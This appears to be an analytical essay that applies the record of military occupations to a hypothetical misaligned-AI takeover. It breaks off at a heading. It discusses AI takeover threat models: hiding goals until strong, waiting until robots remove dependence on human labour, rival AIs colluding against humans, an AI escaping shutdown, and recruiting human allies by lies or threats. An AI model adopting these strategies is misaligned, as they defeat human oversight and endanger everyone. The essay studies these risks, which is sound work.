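# Whether the conditions for successful military occupation could hold under AI rule

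## What made past military occupations succeed or fail?

A military occupation is the control of a territory by an outside power that claims no permanent right to it and intends to leave. The most famous examples, the Allied occupations of Germany and Japan after the Second World War, are not typical. In *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein (2004) examined 24 occupations since 1815 and judged only seven to be clear successes. This record also supplies an argument in the debate over whether artificial intelligence could take control from humanity and keep it. A sceptic may say that if armies with far better weapons have struggled to govern a few million unwilling foreigners, an AI would struggle to govern eight billion people.

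The AI in question is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers and the public do not want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research survey for policymakers, describes two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

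An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain decisive control over human affairs against the wishes of the people affected. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes one possible result as humanity losing control over its future. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) uses the term only when AI systems actively seize power, which excludes people using AI to seize power. Bales also distinguishes three kinds of loss. Under domination, someone holds illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation takes away people's ability to build decent lives, and disenfranchisement takes away humanity's influence over where civilisation goes. Only domination resembles an occupation, whereas an AI could in principle disenfranchise humanity without giving anyone orders.

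Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

The comparison with occupation responds to the claim that AI could defeat humanity without being superhuman. Holden Karnofsky makes this claim in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He argues that if one copy of a system could do roughly what a skilled person can do from a computer, the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That workforce would equal 5 or 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and it could earn money to rent more hardware. The power of roughly human-level AI would therefore come from the number and speed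 of its copies. By "defeat", Karnofsky means that people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". The last two are forms of rule, which a ruler has to maintain year after year.

In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra uses the term self-sufficient AI for systems that have their own factories, mines, chip plants and robots, and could go on maintaining and multiplying themselves if every human died. AI might take over well before it reaches that point. The history of occupation is most relevant to the dependence period, the time after a takeover when the AI still needs human labour.

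### Twenty-four occupations

David Edelstein, a political scientist at Georgetown University, wrote his article on military occupations during the American-led occupation of Iraq, when commentators often cited Germany and Japan as precedents. He argued that studying only the successes cannot show why occupations succeed. His article therefore draws on every war since 1815 in a standard data set and adds occupations that did not follow a war. It excludes from its count four occupations that were then under way (Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq).

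Edelstein counts a case as an occupation only if the occupier intended from the start to hand the territory back, although it did not have to name a date. The occupier also had to take real political control, which excludes brief interventions such as the American ones in Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989. Edelstein includes both security occupations, in which the occupier tries only to stop the territory from becoming a threat, and comprehensive occupations, in which it also tries to rebuild the territory's politics and economy.

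Edelstein judges success from the occupier's side. An occupation succeeds if it protects the occupier's interests long after the troops have gone, and protects them enough to justify the money and troops committed, the lives lost to resistance, the opportunities given up and any rivalries it stirred up. In the Philippines, for example, the United States gained a Pacific base but also a rivalry with Japan. Democracy and prosperity in the occupied country count only so far as they serve the occupier's goals. Edelstein therefore counts the Soviet occupation of North Korea from 1945 to 1948 as a success, because North Korea stayed in the communist bloc throughout the Cold War.

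Seven occupations come out as successes (29 per cent), four as mixed and thirteen as failures (54 per cent). Sorted by when they began, the cases look like this:

| Began | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1920 | France 1815–18 | Ili (in China) 1871–81; Palestine 1919–47; Saar 1920–35 | Egypt 1882–1954; Cuba 1898–1902; Philippines 1898–1945; Cuba 1906–09; Haiti 1915–34; Dominican Republic 1916–24; Istanbul 1918–23; Germany 1918–30; Iraq 1918–32 |
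| 1943–1945 | Italy; western Austria; West Germany; Japan; Ryukyu Islands; North Korea | South Korea | Eastern Austria |
| 1967–1982 | None | None | West Bank and Gaza from 1967; Cambodia 1979–89; Lebanon 1982–2000 |

Six of the eight occupations that began between 1943 and 1945 succeeded. Of the other sixteen, only the three-year occupation of France by the powers that had beaten Napoleon did. Ambition does not seem to have made success less likely, since nine of the seventeen comprehensive occupations succeeded at least in part, compared with two of the seven less ambitious security occupations. Edelstein extended the set to 26 cases for the book version, *Occupational Hazards* (2011), and one reviewer still counts seven successes.

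An occupation can count as a failure here even if it lasted for decades, because the occupier put in too much for what it gained. Britain stayed in Egypt for 72 years, and the United States held the Philippines for 47 years and Haiti for 19, in Haiti with a force of about 2,000. All three are classed as failures for this reason. Some occupiers did leave under pressure, as the British did in Iraq, where popular opposition was widespread. But the table as a whole is better evidence that ruling unwilling people isn't worthwhile than that it is impossible, and the difference matters for judging whether an AI could be dislodged.

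### Why time works against the occupier

Edelstein's explanation begins with a dilemma. Occupations take years to succeed, but people want to govern themselves and lose patience the longer foreigners stay. The occupation of Japan, one of the successes, took almost seven years and an initial force of 450,000 troops. Even a modest security occupation needs years to convince a future government not to cause trouble. In that time, a small nationalist minority can be enough to make the occupation a greater burden than the occupier will accept.

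Occupiers lose patience too. Great powers often take on an occupation because victory has left them little choice, and they want to leave unless vital interests are at stake and the work is visibly going well.

Failed occupations tend to go wrong in stages. At first the occupier underestimates the job, or its leaders play down the difficulty to win support at home. Then costs and resentment grow, while the occupier becomes more entangled in the local economy and finds it harder to leave. In Haiti, for example, the US government felt bound to protect Americans who held Haitian bonds. In the end the occupier must choose between leaving with the work undone and staying as costs keep rising, and Edelstein considers either outcome a failure.

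Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, and its leaders insisted that the occupation would be short. But they found that they could not leave without risking chaos, a rival power at the Suez Canal or an unfriendly government in Cairo. Staying fed Egyptian nationalism, which made an orderly exit harder.

When the United States went to war with Spain in 1898, it passed a law ruling out the annexation of Cuba. Under pressure at home, it ended its occupation in 1902 and handed power to a Cuban government, on the condition, set out in the Platt Amendment, that the Americans would return if unrest broke out. This gave Cuban Liberals, who lost the 1905 elections, a reason to start unrest, and American troops returned in 1906.

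Edelstein writes about states, so applying his dilemma to an AI is an inference. The problem of resentment carries over more easily than the problem of impatience. Outsiders can provoke resentment simply by staying in charge, but impatience depends on the occupier having voters, budgets, other business and a home to return to. A ruler that never meant to leave would not grow impatient, though it might still face all of the resentment.

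### Five conditions that can buy time

An occupier escapes the dilemma if the population is willing to give it time. Edelstein identifies three conditions that make this more likely.

People put up with an occupier more readily when they need its help, above all when war has wrecked their country and they cannot rebuild alone. The broader condition that matters for AI is material benefit, meaning any improvement in people's lives that the ruler provides. A shared threat also helps. If both sides fear the same outside enemy, as West Germans and Americans feared the Soviet Union, the population values the occupier's protection and the occupier has a reason to keep providing it. Edelstein's remaining condition is a believable promise to withdraw. This is a problem of credible commitment. People have reason to believe a promise when whoever made it cannot break it or would suffer for doing so,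 but an army in firm control of a country can usually break its promises with little consequence to itself.

Legitimacy is the belief among the ruled that a ruler has a right to be obeyed, apart from any reward or punishment. In 2004 many politicians argued that the United States could gain it in Iraq by bringing in the United Nations and other countries. Edelstein replies that the benefits of doing so are often overstated, because people are pragmatic and will call an occupation legitimate if it makes them safer and improves their lives. Under the definition above, though, such people are acquiescing out of self-interest. His reply is therefore evidence against one method of gaining legitimacy, but it doesn't establish how much a real belief in the ruler's right to govern would help an occupier.

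The last condition is a supply of collaborators, members of the ruled population who do the work that the ruler's control depends on. The term is morally neutral here and can include a tax clerk. Indirect rule, or governing through local leaders and officials, is the most developed form of this, and Edelstein finds its record mixed. The Americans governed Japan largely through the existing bureaucracy and their zone of Germany directly, and both occupations succeeded. In Haiti, local leaders looked like puppets and won little respect. But Edelstein discusses indirect rule mainly as a way for an occupier to signal that it will leave. For an AI in its dependence period, the more pressing question is whether an occupier could function at all without local staff.

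### How far the evidence reaches

Edelstein does not test for statistical significance because twenty-four cases are too few. Edelstein also calls the coding of success and failure "inherently subjective", but maintains that changing a few marginal cases would not alter the conclusions. Egypt is one disputed case. The historian Niall Ferguson counts it as a success because Britain kept its passage through the canal and, in Ferguson's view, Egyptians ended up better off. Ferguson even recommends Britain's method, which was to keep promising to leave and keep putting it off. Edelstein replies that a power that has rejected annexation should want the benefits without the expense of staying. That argument is much weaker when applied to a ruler with no wish to leave.

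A more serious difficulty is that the successes cluster around 1945. Italy, western Austria and West Germany each fully met all three of Edelstein's conditions, so we cannot tell from these cases how much each condition contributed. Germany and Japan were also unusual in already having modern economies. The United States had prepared by training administrators in both countries' languages and history, at Yale and the University of Virginia among other places. Edelstein adds that the conditions are partly effects of success, since people who see an occupation going well are more inclined to think it necessary and to trust the occupier's word.

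The limit that matters most for AI is the choice of cases. Edelstein excludes colonies and annexed territories because an occupier must intend to leave. He also excludes Germany's wartime control of France, which Germany meant to keep, and Japan's control of much of South-East Asia in the same years. He leaves out Soviet control of Central and Eastern Europe partly because it is hard to name a date before 1989 when it ended. He applies the same rule to borderline cases, including the British mandates in Iraq and Palestine but not the French ones in Syria and Lebanon, because France regarded its presence as more permanent than temporary.

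The rule makes sense for a study of occupation, but it excludes rulers who intend to stay, the kind most people imagine in an AI takeover. For example, the Soviet Union controlled several unwilling countries for four decades, but this is not counted in the table as either a success or a failure.

### The sceptical argument

The case against lasting AI rule has four steps. Acquiescence here means not resisting a ruler, whether from approval, self-interest, fear or resignation.

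1. A ruler can afford lasting control of a large, hostile population only if most people acquiesce.
2. People have acquiesced to outsiders when some of the five conditions held: a shared threat, a believable promise to withdraw, material benefit, legitimacy and local collaborators.
3. None of the five would hold under a misaligned AI.
4. So an AI's rule over people would be costly and fragile.

According to Premise 2, people have acquiesced when some of the conditions held, but the sceptic's conclusion requires the stronger claim that people do not acquiesce when the conditions are missing. Edelstein's cases give that claim some support, since occupiers who lacked the conditions mostly failed. But his standard for failure weighs the occupier's gains against its losses, and a population can acquiesce even when the occupier loses more than it gains. The cases he excluded may also be the ones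 where people acquiesced mainly out of fear and resignation. The stronger claim therefore needs evidence from colonies, conquests and dictatorships, which Edelstein's study was not designed to provide.

Premise 1, that lasting control requires acquiescence, can be challenged in several ways. A misaligned AI might not need to rule people at all, so the difficulty of ruling them would not restrain it. Surveillance might make the public's cooperation unnecessary by exposing resisters before they can organise. Machines might replace the soldiers, police and officials whose obedience human rulers have needed.

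Premise 3 contains five separate predictions, and some could fail while others hold. People and an AI might come to share an enemy. The AI might find a way to make a believable promise to give power back, or it might win acceptance by making people prosperous. People might come to see its rule as legitimate. Some people would probably work for it, though it's uncertain for how long. The historical evidence on each prediction also tests premise 2, because it shows how much each condition helped earlier rulers, including those who never planned to leave.

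The conclusion that AI rule would be resource-intensive and fragile also depends on how people would respond to a ruler that is not human and might be permanent, which past occupations cannot settle. People could resist it harder than they have resisted any foreign army, or they could submit because they don't expect its rule to end.

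## Would a misaligned AI need to rule people at all?

The sceptical argument applies only to an AI that governs people. An AI with decisive power could instead kill them, ignore them or bargain with them.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, lists three reasons why people might die. First, killing people could help an AI to win power or keep it. Second, the AI's industry could make the Earth uninhabitable, perhaps by boiling the oceans, and the AI might care too little about people to use resources to keep them alive. Third, the AI might want people dead.

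Estimates of how likely a misaligned AI is to kill people rather than rule them differ widely. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone than to keep us alive, because it would use up the Earth for resources. A commenter on the online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that a takeover causes billions of deaths closer to 50 per cent than 99. The commenter guesses that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its growth by closer to a month than a year. If so, even a faint preference for keeping people alive might save them. But these figures only make sense if the AI can eventually use resources far beyond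 the Earth, and nobody can check them.

An AI might ignore people if they had nothing it wanted and couldn't stop it, but they probably wouldn't leave it alone. Levin argues in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that people would fight back, and so expects a takeover to bring either relatively few deaths or extinction. People left to themselves could also build a second AI with different goals. To prevent that, an AI would at least have to disarm them and control their computers, which is a limited form of rule. It resembles a security occupation in Edelstein's sense, although that comparison is an inference and not Edelstein's own.

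In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard model of war to conflict between humans and AI. Since war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, there is usually a deal that both would prefer to fighting. They fight anyway when they disagree about who would win, or when neither can trust the other to keep its word. Goldstein limits the model to AI with roughly human levels of power. A much more powerful AI would probably lose little by fighting and so have little reason to bargain, just as people don't negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill.

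Ruling people makes most sense for a misaligned AI if they are useful alive and won't do what it wants on terms it will accept. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, points out that humans could wipe out bees but have good reason to protect them, since bees pollinate crops. So a huge gap in power doesn't by itself lead to extermination. But the bees are safe only as long as nothing else pollinates as well, and human workers would similarly be safe only as long as nothing else could do their work as well.

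### Would trade pay better than conquest?

Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI company Mechanize, thinks a misaligned AI would probably do better by trading within the law than by seizing power. He grants that an AI may have goals that conflict with people's and may hide them while it is weak, but he doubts that it would then grow strong enough to take everything, or that it would gain by trying.

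Barnett's first objection is that there would be many AIs. Wealth and power are usually spread unequally, but one person, company or country rarely holds more than 80 per cent of either. Different companies train different systems, and he sees no strong reason why these, or even copies of one system, would automatically unite against humanity.

Barnett's second objection applies even to an AI that could win a war. War uses up resources and carries some risk of losing everything, while an AI that obeyed the law could become very rich and buy what it wanted. Human weakness would make conquest easier but also less necessary. He accepts that revolutions happen, and has put the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10 per cent.

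Holden Karnofsky's argument that human-level AI could win because there would be so many copies of it conflicts with the first objection. The several hundred million copies he envisages would outnumber the active and reserve members of the American armed forces by more than 100 to one. He thinks rival companies and governments, each with its own AI, would not keep one another in check if the AIs had different goals from people and were willing to cooperate with each other. The outcome would then depend on how the numbers and resources of all the AIs compared with those of all the humans. Barnett and Karnofsky therefore disagree mainly about whether AIs would cooperate, which the number of copies cannot settle.

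The main reply to Barnett's second objection is that the stronger side in a negotiation has no selfish reason to give up more than it would lose by fighting. If an AI could get rid of humanity with little loss to itself, humanity could demand only a little in return for peace, and people need a lot. Housing everyone at the population density of Bangladesh would take up more than 5 per cent of the world's land, and farming now uses about a third of it. As the AI became more powerful, it would lose less by fighting, so it might not keep a deal it had once found acceptable. An AI that hoped to build on the scale of the solar system might also regard decades of war damage on Earth as a minor setback.

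This reply is strong if the AI can do without people, but weaker if it needs them, because a war would then kill its workers and wreck the factories that keep it running. Barnett's case for compromise is therefore strongest while AI still needs human labour. But that need doesn't guarantee a fair bargain. A conqueror who needs workers can pay them, threaten them or do both, and many occupiers have left wages and local offices in place while keeping final authority. It might be hard to tell whether an AI that needs workers is bargaining with people or ruling them.

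### What AI needs people for

In a January 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, describes self-sufficient AI as AI that could outlive humanity. Even an AI capable of running every power station would not yet be self-sufficient if people still ran them, because without those people the power might fail before the AI could build the robots it needed.

An AI's most urgent need is electricity. People operate the power stations and make and install replacement parts. AI Impacts, a research group, concludes that an AI that killed everyone in an economy like today's would also kill itself.

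Chips would become a problem more slowly, since AI Impacts estimates that a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI, lasts about five to seven years. To replace its chips, an AI would need to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto them with lithography machines, and build facilities and power supplies for the new chips. It would also need working transport, because the few companies that dominate each step are scattered across the world. Much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads, and other firms have struggled to copy it.

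In the debate that Asterisk published in 2026, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again. Lee also listed jobs such as climbing telephone poles to replace cables and squeezing through crawl spaces to connect them. A machine might do 99 per cent of such a job and still need a person on site for the rest. Someone also has to be at a mine in Chile if AI needs a resource from it.

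Nobody has mapped all the work that sustains today's AI systems, but Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people, or about 1 per cent of humanity at most. This matters for the comparison with occupation because an AI would need the cooperation of only a particular minority in particular places. Those people would in turn need food, housing and medicine, so the number of people whose work mattered would be larger than the guess suggests.

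### How long could the dependence last?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could arrive within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he allows a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree most about robots. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because their software isn't good enough, and software is improving fast. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing. A human body can also work for decades and heal its own cuts, so a robot that moves well still can't replace a person if its elbow motor wears out after a week.

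Lee's pessimism comes partly from reporting on earlier machines. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He also expects Waymo, the self-driving car company, to take years to provide most taxi rides, even though its technology works. Once somebody builds a humanoid robot that can match a person, he would expect it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

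Cotra argues that AI could acquire the engineers' unwritten knowledge. Companies have a financial reason to train AI on valuable factory work, and a more intelligent AI could learn an unfamiliar job as people do, by reading the textbook and making mistakes. She also thinks AI might bypass ordinary robots by inventing tiny, perhaps partly biological, machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades.

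In the exchange most relevant to AI rule, Cotra asked about a halfway stage in which AI did all the thinking and people did unskilled physical work. They would wear cameras and earpieces so that the AI could tell them what to do. Lee agreed that this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. But when Cotra suggested that a thousand people might be enough, he said it would take tens of millions. He also hoped that people wouldn't put up with it, which is the same political objection that the sceptic makes.

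### Which work would machines take over first?

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, puts the earpiece stage at the start of a longer sequence. Forethought expects AI to automate thinking before physical work, because there is more data on office tasks and software avoids the frictions of the physical world. People would therefore keep doing manual work while AI planned it. An AI could monitor workers through cameras and microphones, advise each of them as they worked, and coordinate large projects from moment to moment.

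Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold without better robots. Individual workers might become twice as productive, better management might triple firms' output, and the number of manual workers might double as AI took over office jobs. Together these would raise output 12-fold, which Forethought rounds down to ten. It describes the whole analysis as rough.

In the next stage, robots would replace the workers and build more robots. The world's robot population most recently took six years to double. Forethought thinks this could fall to about a year with existing physical technology, if capable AI were cheap and plentiful. One of its two methods starts from American manufacturing, whose yearly output is worth about half as much as the buildings and machines it uses. At that rate, factories could reproduce themselves in about two years, and Forethought expects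 AI management and round-the-clock operation to shorten this.

The last stage is nanotechnology, or building with machines on a very small scale. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so Forethought treats days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for machines too.

Forethought describes economic growth and does not discuss how an AI would govern. But the sequence it describes suggests that employers could build much of the system for directing human workers before any takeover. Workers might already be used to taking instructions from an AI, and a misaligned AI could inherit this arrangement instead of having to impose it.

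Robots are still few compared with human workers. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), in its *Press Releases* (2026), counted five million industrial robots in factories in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. That is roughly one for every 66 manufacturing workers. Most industrial robots do a narrow job in a fixed place, so the humanoid figures are more relevant to the work Lee has in mind.

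Those figures are growing much faster. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put shipments at more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, almost four times the number a year before, and projected over 50,000 for the whole year. *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper DIGITIMES, reported Counterpoint figures showing that the year's total had passed 38,000 by the end of September. The counts are not very reliable. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that puts China's shipments alone at more than 40,000 in the first half of the year, nearly twice Counterpoint's figure for the world.

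Lee told Asterisk that a rapid rise in humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. On numbers alone, the evidence has moved towards Cotra's view. If production doubled every year from 50,000 in 2026, manufacturers would have built 100 million robots by 2036, the year by which she thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not. But this assumes that none of the robots wear out, and Lee's worry is that they will. Most of them are also used outside industry. In Counterpoint's half-year figures, only 13 per cent of humanoids went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to logistics, and DIGITIMES attributes the recent growth mainly to shops, theme parks and public places. Robots that greet visitors do little to reduce AI's dependence on miners and electricians.

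### Two cases, and why an AI might wait

Whether the history of occupation applies depends on which of two cases we have in mind.

The first is roughly human-level AI in the dependence period, when it has taken control but people still run many of the mines, power stations and chip factories. Karnofsky's scenario fits this case. He accepts that people could switch off the servers if they discovered a plot early, so the AIs would first need somewhere safe to operate. They would rely on people even before taking over, because they might use money, lies, threats or promises of better treatment later to recruit human allies who would rent property and computers for them.

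The second case is self-sufficient AI, which needs no human labour. The boundary between the cases may be hard to see, and Cotra expects a period when nobody is sure whether the last few human workers are replaceable.

Like a military occupier, an AI in the dependence period has to get work out of people who would prefer to be rid of it. Workers can strike, go slow or damage equipment, and killing many of them would worsen the labor shortage. A general strike would achieve nothing against a self-sufficient AI. Such an AI might still govern people to stop them from building a rival, or because it had some reason to want them alive, but it could survive failing to govern them. The five conditions for a successful occupation therefore matter mainly in the dependence period. Even then, they could become less important early on if an AI automated its police and armies before its mines.

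A misaligned AI has a good reason to wait, because if it behaved well, people could build the robots that would make them unnecessary. Cotra expects companies to automate AI production as soon as they can, because it will be profitable, and doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Cotra also notes that once AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough.

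Waiting would also solve a problem that AI Impacts raises. An AI couldn't be confident that it could run its own supply chain until it had tried, and people would notice an AI secretly making chips much more easily than one hiding its goals. If companies were handing that work to the AI anyway, it could practise openly.

But delay is risky, because developers might discover the AI's real goals or replace it with a newer model, or another AI might seize power first. An AI that expected to lose its advantage might act early and accept that it would need people for a while. Cotra considers it plausible that AI could take over and stay firmly in control while people still did essential physical work. AI Impacts is more doubtful that an AI could secure this labour, since it would have to enslave or persuade skilled workers all over the world, which is harder than winning over one chosen group.

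Cotra's forecast implies that an AI that took over today would depend on people for about ten years, and Lee's implies about fifty. The AI might shorten that period by putting everyone to work on robots, while war damage or sabotage might lengthen it. Even ten years is longer than the Allied occupation of Japan.

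## Could people and an AI ruler share an enemy?

Of the three conditions Edelstein tested, a shared threat is most closely associated with success. He sorted his 24 occupations by whether the territory faced an outside enemy that both occupier and population recognised, a threat from internal divisions, or neither.

| Threat to the territory | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside enemy that both sides feared (7 cases) | 6 | 1 | 0 |
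| No such threat (11 cases) | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Divisions within the territory (6 cases) | 0 | 1 | 5 |

A shared enemy makes the population more patient and also keeps the occupier committed, because the occupier doesn't want a rival to take a valuable territory. The Americans went into Haiti partly because they feared Germany would threaten the approach to the Panama Canal. Once that danger passed, they had little reason to continue an occupation that was going badly, and they left in 1934.

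Both sides also have to fear the same thing. Egyptians wanted to be rid of all Europeans, so British protection against France was worth little to them.

John McCloy, who ran the American occupation of West Germany from 1949 to 1952, recalled that in Berlin "we could do no wrong". Soviet-controlled territory surrounded the city, and Berliners wanted the Americans to be seen there. Further west, where the danger seemed more remote, people criticised the Americans more. In Japan, the prime minister Yoshida Shigeru doubted the occupation's democratic reforms and was anxious for the Americans to leave. But he believed that without them Soviet troops would have entered Hokkaido, the northern island, and divided Japan as they had divided Germany and Korea. He wrote that the Japanese should be grateful to General MacArthur for that alone.

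South Korea is the mixed case. Its American-backed leaders said they shared Washington's fear of the Soviet Union, partly because they did and partly because saying so secured American support. The public was more sceptical of both the Americans and the conservative government they supported. Edelstein counts the threat as shared because many political leaders believed in it, but popular resistance kept the occupation from being a full success. An AI that had convinced presidents and generals of a common danger might likewise have much less support than it appeared to.

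All seven cases with a shared outside enemy date from the end of the Second World War, when other conditions were often favourable. A few comparisons help separate the effect of a shared enemy from the effects of those conditions. After the First World War, Germans needed help, the Allies had made a believable promise to leave, and American troops in the Rhineland expected hatred but found almost none. But there was no common enemy, the Allies disagreed about what the occupation was for, and the occupation collapsed early. North Koreans didn't need help to rebuild, yet the Soviet occupation succeeded. A shared threat isn't essential, since the occupation of France after Napoleon succeeded without one. Belief in a common enemy, like Edelstein's other conditions, may also be partly a result of success.

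The Soviet threat helped the Americans because people thought Soviet rule would be worse. For an AI to benefit in the same way, people would have to fear something more than they feared the AI, and the AI would have to be able to protect them from it. Edelstein notes that some people under occupation may see the occupier as the greatest danger they face. An AI that had just seized power would probably start in that position, but so did the Americans in Germany, which they had just defeated in a war.

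### Rival AIs

An enemy that threatened both people and the ruling AI would most likely be another AI. Suppose the ruler needs human workers, while a rival doesn't and would clear people away to make room for its factories. People would have good reason to prefer the ruler, and the ruler would have good reason to defend its workforce. The people would then be in much the same position as the Berliners.

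A misaligned AI ruler may have most reason to fear a rival that people want. If engineers secretly built an AI to free humanity, the ruler could call it a threat to everyone, but many people would hope that the new AI won. The ruler and its subjects would then disagree about who the enemy was, as the British and the Egyptians did.

Rival AIs might also make peace with each other. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project written as a story, the leading American and Chinese AIs have different goals but secretly agree to support each other against humans. They later design a joint successor to replace them both, and each side can check that the other is installing it, so neither has to rely on trust. In the group's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), even an AI on humanity's side makes a deal with two misaligned AIs that are threatening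 war. The misaligned AIs get three-quarters of the universe beyond Earth, and the rest goes to the United States and its allies.

These stories show how AIs could settle their differences, but they are not evidence that AIs would do so. An AI that expected to do badly from such a bargain might prefer to warn people about the others, and people could reward it through courts and contracts, which a conspiracy of AIs couldn't use. After a takeover, though, people would have much less to offer such an AI.

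Even an AI ruler that wanted to protect people might fail. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), attack may be so much easier than defence that friendly AIs could not guarantee safety from a single hostile one. The attacker could prepare in secret, release a lethal and highly contagious virus, and then release others while the defenders were still dealing with the first.

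A virus would also leave the ruler's machines unharmed. American soldiers in Berlin would have been among the first to die in a Soviet attack, which made it easier to believe that the United States would defend the city. An AI that needed workers would have a similar stake in people's survival, but a self-sufficient AI would not. It would have little to lose by abandoning them, as the United States had little to lose by abandoning Haiti after the German threat had gone.

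The danger might also have to feel close, as it did in Berlin. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. If an AI ruler warned of a hostile AI on the other side of the world, people might likewise believe the warning but give it low priority.

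### Pandemics and natural disasters

People already fear other dangers to humanity. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American adults to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The most common choice was nuclear war, at 55 per cent, while 34 per cent chose climate change and 26 per cent a pandemic. A capable AI might well protect people from a natural pandemic better than governments have, by designing vaccines and organising their delivery. It might also quickly get food and shelter to people after an earthquake.

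But a virus would not replace the AI with a worse ruler. Yoshida valued the American occupation because he thought the alternative was Soviet control, whereas people in a pandemic need a vaccine but don't need its maker to govern them. If they became more willing to obey, it would be because the AI had improved their lives, which is the separate condition of material benefit. The Soviet threat also lasted for decades, while people may stop tolerating emergency rule once the emergency ends.

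The AI might not share the danger either. An earthquake could wreck its power stations and chip factories, but disease would harm it only by killing or disabling workers. Climate change would last longer than a pandemic, but the AI's own industry might be making it worse. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy eventually grows too fast to avoid pollution.

### When the enemy is other people

Nuclear war, the danger Americans chose most often, comes from other people. In an earlier poll, YouGov found that concern about nuclear weapons or world war did not differ by age, while adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to worry about AI ending humanity. An AI might therefore win support more easily by offering protection from a hostile country than from another AI.

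An AI ruler that promised to protect Americans from China would probably appeal to some of them far more than others. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults. Three times as many thought China was ahead in AI as thought the United States was, and 43 per cent considered it extremely or very important for their country to lead. That view was much more common among Republicans (54 per cent) than Democrats (34 per cent), and among people over 65 (56 per cent) than those under 30 (26 per cent). The questions were about leadership rather than fear, so the results are only a rough guide to how Americans would respond to such a promise.

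In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a misaligned AI called Agent-4 escapes after the American government orders its shutdown. It contacts leaders in several dozen countries and admits that they have reason to distrust it, but tells them to distrust the United States more. More than a dozen governments, including those of India, Brazil and Russia, start using it. America's closest allies join a diplomatic and economic quarantine of those countries.

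Quarrels like this could help an AI take power, much as Cortés found allies among the Aztecs' enemies. The quarrels would be less useful once the AI ruled everyone, because a world ruler has no foreign enemies. Two hostile nations under one AI would be rival groups inside its territory. This situation resembles Edelstein's internal-threat cases, such as Iraq and Palestine under the British and Lebanon under Israel, though he doesn't consider a world ruler.

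Internal divisions damage an occupation because an occupier that protects one group obstructs another. Edelstein thinks an occupier can succeed despite these divisions only if the groups want to stay together under its protection and the occupier believes a break-up would endanger it. An AI might meet the second requirement more easily than a foreign army, since in the dependence period it would need mines and factories in many countries. But it would still have to satisfy the groups it hadn't favoured.

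Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine humanity splitting over whether to accept AI government. Two AIs take control of the internet and many of the world's robots, and announce it. More than a few per cent of people, but fewer than half, accept them as a government because they would rather join a rising power than oppose it. The AIs help these supporters win the world war that follows, which kills a large part of humanity.

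The survivors live pleasantly, and many fall in love with AIs whose job is to keep them calm. The ruling AIs build a robot economy that can run without people. Once it is ready, the AIs use humans and the rest of the living world as fuel and building material.

Critch and Tsimerman present this as one possibility and don't estimate its likelihood. If they are right that a minority could be enough, an AI would only need supporters and machines that could defeat everyone else, not an enemy that all of humanity feared. But such a war would set back an AI that still needed workers, and it would give the AI's supporters a common enemy only while the fighting lasted. After the victory, the AI would need another way to keep their loyalty until its robots were ready.

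### Invented enemies

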